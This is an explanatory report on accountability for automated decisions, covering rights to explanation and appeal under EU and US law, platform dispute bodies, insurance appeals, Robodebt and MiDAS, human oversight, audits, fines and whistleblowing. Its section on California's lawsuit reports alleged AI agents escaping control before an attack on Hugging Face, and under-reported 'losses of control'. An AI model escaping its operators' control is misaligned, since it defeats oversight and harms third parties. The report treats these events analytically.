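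According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

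The supermarket would come close to what the court described if it told the applicant, "We found no forklift licence, and with one you would have scored 64." She can check this short explanation against what she knows. It would not tell her whether the software treats other applicants fairly, so this right complements an audit but cannot replace one.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions that rely on the output of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, if the person affected believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also applies when a human took part in the decision. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same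 right, and it does not entitle anyone to a new decision.

It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. Its original start date was 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment that delayed the rules on high-risk systems changed the dates only for Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on that reading people have had the right since August. A deployer could argue that no system is formally high-risk until December 2027, because the rules classifying systems as high-risk are in the sections of Chapter III that SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists as postponed.

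Even on the more generous reading, people may have a right to ask companies for an explanation sixteen months before the Act requires those companies to disclose their use of a high-risk system to them. Deployers' duty to inform people does not begin until 2 December 2027 (Data Protection Report, 2026). The GDPR partly fills this gap because it already requires notice of fully automated decisions.

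### State rules in the United States

American rules vary by state. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, but the law does not let applicants appeal. In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a broader law that would let people correct wrong data and appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible, but it postponed the law before any of these rights took effect.

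California's privacy regulations will cover more of the steps from January 2027. A business that uses automated technology to make significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care will have to give notice beforehand and explain the result on request. It will also usually have to let people opt out, unless they can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to change the decision.

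The regulations apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, but they define human involvement strictly. The person has to know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. A recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it would not meet this definition. However, an employer can refuse both the opt-out and the appeal if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the software works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. The forklift applicant might then receive a notice and an explanation but have no appeal in which to submit her licence.

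### Disputes with online platforms

Platforms in the EU have handled far more appeals than employers have. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires most platforms to let users complain about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account, and forbids them to settle these complaints by automated means alone. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users had contested 165 million decisions in this way by February 2026, and that platforms reversed about 30 percent of them.

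In these complaints the platform is judging itself. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. There are now eleven such bodies, and all of them are free for users. One of the busiest is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these results for April 2025 to March 2026:

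| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Overturned the platform by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users therefore won 88 percent of the time, but mostly because the platform had not sent the Centre the disputed content. A default decision does not show whether the platform was right. Where the Centre could see the content, it sided with the user in 59 percent of cases, overturning 63 percent of decisions to leave reported content up and 52 percent of decisions to take content down. These percentages do not measure how often platforms are wrong in general, because users chose which decisions to dispute and platforms supplied the content in only some cases.

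People who had lost their accounts fared worst. More than 5,000 of their disputes were eligible, but the Centre received enough material to review fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in about a third of those. The other suspended users could at best get a default ruling, which gave the platform no reasons to reconsider.

Decisions under Article 21 are not binding either. Platforms only have to engage with the process in good faith, and Appeals Centre Europe often isn't told whether they followed its rulings. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, keeps better records of this. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the eventual outcome matched User Rights' recommendation almost 90 percent of the time at TikTok but about 13 percent at Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7 percent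 at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in platforms complying, but the gap between the two companies is too large for presentation to explain.

The design that first persuaded legislators was stricter than the final law. In a laboratory game, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec found that outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate. Rulings in the game were binding, and the complainant paid for the review, with the platform refunding the fee only if it lost. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, point out that the final law made rulings non-binding and makes platforms pay whether they win or lose. They think this rewards dispute bodies for handling many cases and does little to reward platforms for getting decisions right.

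Sullivan and his co-authors write from their experience with a working group of platforms, which would save money if users paid a fee, but their point about incentives is sound. Eder and colleagues partly answer it by arguing that a platform that moderates better will face fewer disputes and so pay less overall. A fee would also deter some users with good cases. Only Hungary's body charged users, about €10, and its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026.

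The European Commission is looking at several of these problems. Its November 2026 summary, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, lists exchanging case information and implementing rulings among five areas of difficulty. At the end of that month, the Commission made binding Meta's commitments to simplify its own complaint systems, and Meta has four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The commitments may help users appeal to Meta, but Meta can still disregard an outside body that disagrees with it.

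### Appeals by Medicare Advantage patients

Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance that the US government funds, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Their insurers often require prior authorization, which means they must approve a treatment before they cover it. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests in 2025. Of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed, 67 percent were overturned.

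The 2025 figures do not show how many people appealed, because insurers did not have to publish that. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) uses an older but fuller dataset. In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7 percent of the total. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. That is about 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. The 2025 figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the two years are not directly comparable and do not show that appeals have become less successful.

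Insurers use AI to review only some requests, and neither dataset separates those from the rest. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of such technology. Until insurers report those numbers, the figures are evidence of how appeals work, but not of how often AI is wrong.

A successful appeal does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor sent later. KFF found that the share of appealed denials overturned varied widely between companies. Centene overturned more than 90 percent, and Kaiser Permanente 40 percent.

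Outside review may put some pressure on insurers to reverse denials. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care plans, which cover people on low incomes, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic review. The Medicaid plans overturned 47 percent of appealed denials, and the marketplace plans 43 percent. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers consider appeals more carefully the first time. That is plausible, though the patients and treatments in these programmes also differ.

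### The denials nobody appeals

A hypothetical insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 100 of them, and reviewers reverse 80. The 80 percent reversal rate applies only to the appealed denials and may not hold for the other 900, which nobody has reviewed. If 40 percent of those were also wrong, 360 errors would stand, more than four times as many as the appeals corrected.

The reversal rate cannot be applied to the other 900 because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose reviewers are always right. Let *e* be the share of all denials that are wrong, *a* the chance that a patient appeals a wrong denial, and *b* the chance that a patient appeals a correct one. The reversal rate is then

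*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

This equals *e* only if *a* and *b* are the same. In the example, 440 of the 1,000 denials are wrong, so *e* is 0.44. Patients appeal 80 of the 440 wrong denials, or 18 percent, and 20 of the 560 correct ones, or under 4 percent. Wrongly denied patients are about five times as likely to appeal, which raises the reversal rate to 80 percent.

The bias could also run the other way. The sickest patients may have the strongest claims and the least energy to appeal, while a patient with a persistent doctor may appeal a weak case. The number of errors among the other 900 denials could be anything from zero to 900, judging from the appeals alone.

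In 2023, patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that nH Predict, a tool for predicting how long patients need care after leaving hospital, had an error rate of more than 90 percent. The figure was the share of denials that were reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth replied that it did not use the tool to decide coverage. Even if it had, the share reversed would not have been the tool's error rate, because according to the lawsuit only a tiny fraction of patients appealed.

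The remedy is to check some cases that nobody appealed. If the invented insurer chose 200 of its 900 unappealed cases at random and independent doctors found 80 wrong, the true error rate among the 900 would probably be between 34 and 46 percent. The researchers in Gujarat similarly rechecked pollution readings that no one had complained about.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long automated errors can continue when few people manage to overturn them. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to identify people who had been overpaid welfare. Payments depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only annual income, so the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

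Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits while earning nothing for the other half. The student's annual income of A$13,000, averaged over 26 fortnights, came to A$500 a fortnight, so the student appeared to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The government demanded repayment unless the student could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old. It wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion in this way from more than 400,000 people.

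A scheme this large did attract attention. By early 2017 newspapers were reporting many complaints, and the ombudsman and a Senate committee investigated. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and from that year several tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings in court, where it might have lost publicly. It accepted them in the individual cases, which the tribunal did not publish, but kept averaging everyone else's income. The appeals therefore failed at the last step, the correction of similar cases.

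Litigation finally stopped the scheme. In one test case, the government cancelled the debt before the court could rule. Deanna Amato brought a second case with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. A class action and refunds followed, and in 2023 a royal commission concluded that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

Michigan's MiDAS system, introduced in 2013, checked for unemployment fraud by comparing claimants' records with those of their employers. It sent questions to anyone whose records did not match, but many of the questions went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If claimants did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud with no human involved. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took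 it from wages and tax refunds. Many claimants first learned of the accusation this way, after their time to appeal had run out.

The state later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself, and found 85 percent of them wrong. Claimants' lawyers, journalists and state auditors had exposed the problem, and a federal lawsuit in 2015 pushed the state to stop the fully automated findings. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the victims could seek damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

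Cockburn proposes special tribunals for people harmed by AI, modelled on employment tribunals. They would have technical experts and could order an organisation to disclose its records, pay damages, and correct or stop a practice. Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that the power to correct or stop a practice matters most. Australia already had an accessible tribunal whose members understood the fault, but each of their rulings changed only one debt.

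### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Many laws assume that a person who checks an algorithm's output will notice errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on this assumption and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. They tend to defer to bad advice, and they are often wrong when they overrule an algorithm. Green also argued that the promise of human oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and lets an agency blame the front-line worker when something goes wrong.

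Even experts can defer too much to AI. In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were right 20 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

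Human reviewers sometimes barely look at the cases they decide. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine tests, but 1.2 seconds is too short to consider a patient's circumstances.

Defenders of human review blame these failures on working conditions. Cockburn, who works for an engineering company, argues that oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has the time, training, information and authority to change the outcome. Otherwise the reviewer takes the blame without having any control. He offers no test of this opinion, but some evidence supports it.

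In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child neglect see a computer-generated risk score before they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, and they could overrule it, in some cases with a supervisor's approval. They were clearly not just copying the score, though the study does not show that their decisions were right.

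In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of them was better alone. They tended to do better together on tasks where the people alone were more accurate than the AI. Human review therefore seems most useful where the reviewer has knowledge that the software lacks.

That makes an appeal different from routine sign-off. A recruiter who approves the software's rejections sees the same incomplete record the software used, while one who handles an appeal also sees the forklift licence. Most of Green's evidence concerns people who work alongside an algorithm, so it is a stronger argument against relying on routine sign-off than against appeals. Staff involvement was also a weak safeguard in Michigan. Staff had some part in about 22,600 further fraud findings, and 44 percent of those were wrong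 too. That is better than 85 percent, though the cases may have been different.

Green wants agencies to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it. The supermarket could test its reviewers by mixing in applications with known mistakes and counting how many they catch. It would also have to decide which cases they review. Carefully reviewing a million applications, at ten minutes each, would take about 90 people a year. Reviewing 20,000 appeals, at half an hour each, would take about six people a year. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen rejections that nobody appealed, also at half an hour each, would take one person a little over three months and would let the supermarket estimate how many mistakes the appeals had missed.

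## What turns a finding into a change

Suppose the supermarket checks a random sample of its rejections and finds that the software turned away many women whose licences were in a former name. Correcting the fault and reconsidering the old applications would both cost money. The supermarket may do both anyway, because it is embarrassed or wants good staff. If it would rather do nothing, somebody has to make doing nothing cost it more than doing both.

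### Who can impose a consequence

A regulator can fine the supermarket. A court can order it to fix the software and punish it if it ignores the order. Shoppers can leave, and the supermarket, as a customer of the software's developer, can cancel its contract, much as Google drove Symantec out of the certificate business by having Chrome reject its certificates. Customers can do this without a law or a judge, but only if they hear about the problem and have another supplier.

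An insurer that covers discrimination claims has a reason to read a company's audits and charge more after a bad one. The higher premium comes before any lawsuit, so it can influence a company that expects never to be sued. But insurers set prices from past claims, and few of those have involved AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to business liability policies, and those that do have no reason to inspect the risks they exclude.

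Dismissal penalizes the person who made the decision, whereas a fine mostly falls on shareholders. But the wrong person can be removed, as when Arthur Andersen moved a partner off the Enron work at Enron's request. Courts can also sometimes hold executives liable. In a June 2026 lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT users, the Florida Attorney General asked a court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

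### When a violation stops paying

Let *g* be what a company gains from a violation, *F* the penalty, and *p* the chance that the company is caught and has to pay it. On average, the violation stops paying when

*pF* > *g*

New York's maximum fine for one missing hiring audit is $547,500 a year. If an audit would cost an employer $55,000, skipping it is cheaper on average unless the chance of the full fine is above about 10 percent. The State Comptroller found enforcement weak, so many employers could reasonably think the chance is lower.

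Before a company pays a penalty, somebody has to examine the company, notice the violation and prove it well enough to punish it. If each step succeeds half the time, *p*, the chance of a penalty, is only one in eight. Doubling the number of inspections would double *p*, but so would doubling the share of proven violations that lead to a penalty.

A fixed maximum fine deters a company less as it grows, because the gain from a violation often grows too. Suppose a developer skips a safety test, releases its model early and earns an extra 0.1 percent of its annual revenue, or about nine hours of sales. The table shows how likely a penalty must be to make this unprofitable.

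| Annual revenue | Gain | Chance needed if the maximum fine is $1 million | Chance needed if the maximum fine is 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500,000 | 50% | 10% |
| $800 million | $800,000 | 80% | 10% |
| $50 billion | $50 million | Even certainty is not enough | 10% |

Some gains do not grow this way. Writing a transparency report costs a large developer little more than a small one, so a fixed fine may still be enough to make the large one write it. The formula also assumes that companies decide purely by calculation and estimate *p* accurately. Their managers may obey the law because it is the law, or break it because they are sure nobody will notice.

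### Village roads in Indonesia

Economists have long argued that the right combination of monitoring and punishment can control corruption. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a gravel road with government money. It also tested whether ordinary villagers could do the monitoring.

In 283 of the villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that government auditors would certainly inspect the project. The usual chance was about 4 percent. The auditors would also read out their findings at a public village meeting.

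Olken separately varied how many people took part in the meetings where officials explained their spending. Normally only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, and villagers thought it rude to attend uninvited. In about two-thirds of the villages, his team distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. Half of these villages also received anonymous comment forms, and the team read out a summary of the answers.

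To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, then compared the likely cost with what officials said they had spent. Some material always gets lost during construction, so Olken built four short roads to find out how much.

In villages without the extra audits, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the main road materials and labour was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. The 8.5-point difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but a similar difference met it when Olken included small related works such as culverts and retaining walls. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than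 those still waiting for a visit. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have reduced missing spending more than the auditors' corrections did.

The invitations increased attendance by about 40 percent, but neither they nor the comment forms significantly changed total missing spending. The invitations did reduce missing wages. Workers know when they have not been paid and have good reason to complain, whereas a villager who spends a day checking the gravel shares the benefit with everyone who uses the road. Materials made up about three-quarters of the cost, so the effect on wages barely changed the total. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because village officials could steer the forms to their supporters.

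Even when officials knew an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors found at least one problem in 90 percent of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and would not have proved theft in court. Prosecutions were rare, and officials had more to fear from public shame and from losing future projects or an election. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimated that an audit reduced missing spending to about 6 percent. Officials facing audits also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check.

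The experiment covered one kind of project in two provinces, and its measure of missing spending depends on Olken's estimate of normal losses. The result on villagers' participation is also less settled than it first appeared. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the data in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*. They found that greater participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not where one was coming. They argue that people stop watching when they expect auditors to do it.

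### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) uses the lottery to study the audits' later effects. The sample contained 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (Varella, 2020), so the lottery had picked some municipalities more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan could therefore compare municipalities that the government had already audited with similar ones that it was auditing for the first time.

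Corruption was 8 percent lower in the municipalities that had been audited before. An audit also made later legal action, such as a prosecution, 20 percent more likely. Both figures are relative changes rather than percentage-point changes.

Audits can deter corruption because mayors fear being voted out or taken to court. To separate these effects, Avis and colleagues built a mathematical model of how mayors behave. Brazilian mayors cannot serve more than two terms in a row, so a second-term mayor cannot run for immediate re-election. In the model, most of the reduction in corruption came from the threat of consequences other than losing elections. This conclusion is less certain than the 8 percent figure because it depends on the model's assumptions. The corruption data also came from the auditors, so mayors who had learned to hide corruption better would look more honest.

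Elections seem to have mattered more in Indonesia, where prosecutions of village officials were rare. In both countries, audits worked best where officials had reason to fear a penalty. The effect sizes are hard to compare because Olken measured how officials responded to an audit they knew was coming, while the Brazilian study measured corruption after an audit had taken place.

These studies count against the idea that having many watchers is enough, although the reanalysis suggests that watchers can help where nobody else is checking. What the watchers can see and what they stand to lose matter more than how many there are. ChatGPT users who are charged twice are like the unpaid road workers, because they can see the problem and it costs them money. Users trying to judge OpenAI's safety tests are more like the villagers wondering how deep the gravel is, but the villagers could dig to find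 out, while users have no way to check the tests.

### Naming companies in public

Publicity sometimes works without a legal penalty, as it did with OSHA's press releases about unsafe workplaces. An early example in AI began in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses whether a face in a photograph is a man's or a woman's. They named the three companies, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, and showed that the software made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

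In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The new audit also covered two companies that the first had not named. Amazon's software misclassified about 31 percent of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified about 23 percent.

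The pressure therefore appears to have worked only on the companies named. But the first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, so nobody knows whether they improved in the meantime. Five companies are also too few to rule out other explanations. The named companies knew which test they had failed and had a strong reason to do better on that one, though new training data would probably help with other photographs too.

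Amazon disputed the 2019 study's methods. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it suspended police use of its face-recognition software, and IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. The protests probably mattered more than the audits, though the audits had given critics specific evidence. *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2023) found that it was still difficult to turn audits into corporate accountability.

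### Fines under AI and platform laws

Current laws differ greatly in how much a large developer could lose:

| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

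Under the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, only large developers can be fined for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement or breaking their own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

Both states considered much larger fines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists California's cut in its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million among changes that answered opponents' concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million.

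An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of the computing used to train a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the limits as 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing to train a model could have been fined $100 million for its first violation, a hundred times the present maximum.

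SB 53 does not appear to have led to any fines so far. In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second complaint against OpenAI. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments, including for loss of control.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for poor transparency, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission objected to X's misleading blue "verified" badges, its inadequate database of advertisements and its restrictions on researchers' access to public data.

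### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026, after the July attack on Hugging Face, and on 16 November it sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and main company in San Francisco. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it admitted to investigators. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies.

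OpenAI rejects this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI company has found. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of its unfair-competition law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be at most $400,000. But in an earlier case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted misleading brochures and other communications separately, and the penalties came to $302 million. A count based on OpenAI's statements to its users could also be very large.

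California is also asking for a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and for any profits it made from the alleged violations. The order could matter more than the fine, because OpenAI would have to test its models differently. But the judge would need to specify what safe testing involves, and someone would have to check that OpenAI was doing it.

Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman is less than three weeks old, and no ruling has been reported. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

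### Protecting employees who report wrongdoing

An employee who reports a violation raises the chance of a penalty, often at much lower cost than an inspection. If employees' reports raise that chance from 2 to 10 percent, they deter a company as much as a fivefold increase in the fine would. Employees who report take a large personal risk, because an employer can dismiss them and give poor work as the reason.

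SB 53 makes it harder for developers to retaliate against employees who report problems. Employees who sue have to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues and order the developer to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

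A large developer has to send monthly updates to any employee who uses its anonymous reporting channel. It also has to share reports every quarter with its directors and officers (except anyone a report accuses), which makes it harder for directors to say they didn't know about a problem.

SB 53's special protections cover only safety staff, so a salesperson who discovers that the company lied about a test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although outside workers can see problems too. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not mention journalists.

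*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found whistleblower protections in seven. New York's RAISE Act is one of the two without them. CSIS considers their removal from the act a missed opportunity, because they are inexpensive and give early warning of problems.

### Could heavy penalties encourage silence?

If reporting an incident leads to a large fine, a company has a reason to hide it. Suppose the fine is $10 million and there is a 20 percent chance that anyone else discovers the incident. Hiding it costs $2 million on average, while reporting it costs $10 million. Raising the fine for all companies, including those that report, makes reporting even less attractive.

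The regulator can fine companies less if they come forward. With a fine of $1.9 million, reporting would cost a company slightly less than silence. The company would still have almost as much reason to prevent the incident, because the incident's expected cost would fall only from $2 million to $1.9 million. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this argument in 1994. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the $10 million fine for companies that report and fine those that conceal an incident $60 million, which would raise the expected cost of silence to $12 million.

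Neither approach helps if the company avoids finding out about incidents, for example by not looking for them or by discouraging staff from writing them down. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of its agents' escape in the weeks before the July attack. A law that rewards reporting therefore also needs to require companies to monitor and keep logs.

American aviation protects people who report their own mistakes. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If the aviation regulator learns of a violation some other way, it normally doesn't fine or suspend a pilot who reported it within ten days, as long as the violation was accidental. The protection does not cover crimes.

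The small number of frontier developers would make AI incidents harder to anonymise. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, but it does not guarantee that the Attorney General will never use one against the developer. Confidentiality also keeps other companies from learning from a developer's penalties and mistakes.

A safe harbour rule could protect companies from penalties if they report incidents promptly and completely. SB 53's good-faith exemption is a narrow version of this. A wider one could still let courts order changes, and could exclude deliberate violations and incidents that a company reported only after someone else had found them. Without such a rule, developers watching OpenAI's case may decide to tell investigators less. But they may also notice that if OpenAI had published all the incidents earlier, California could not accuse it of hiding most of them.
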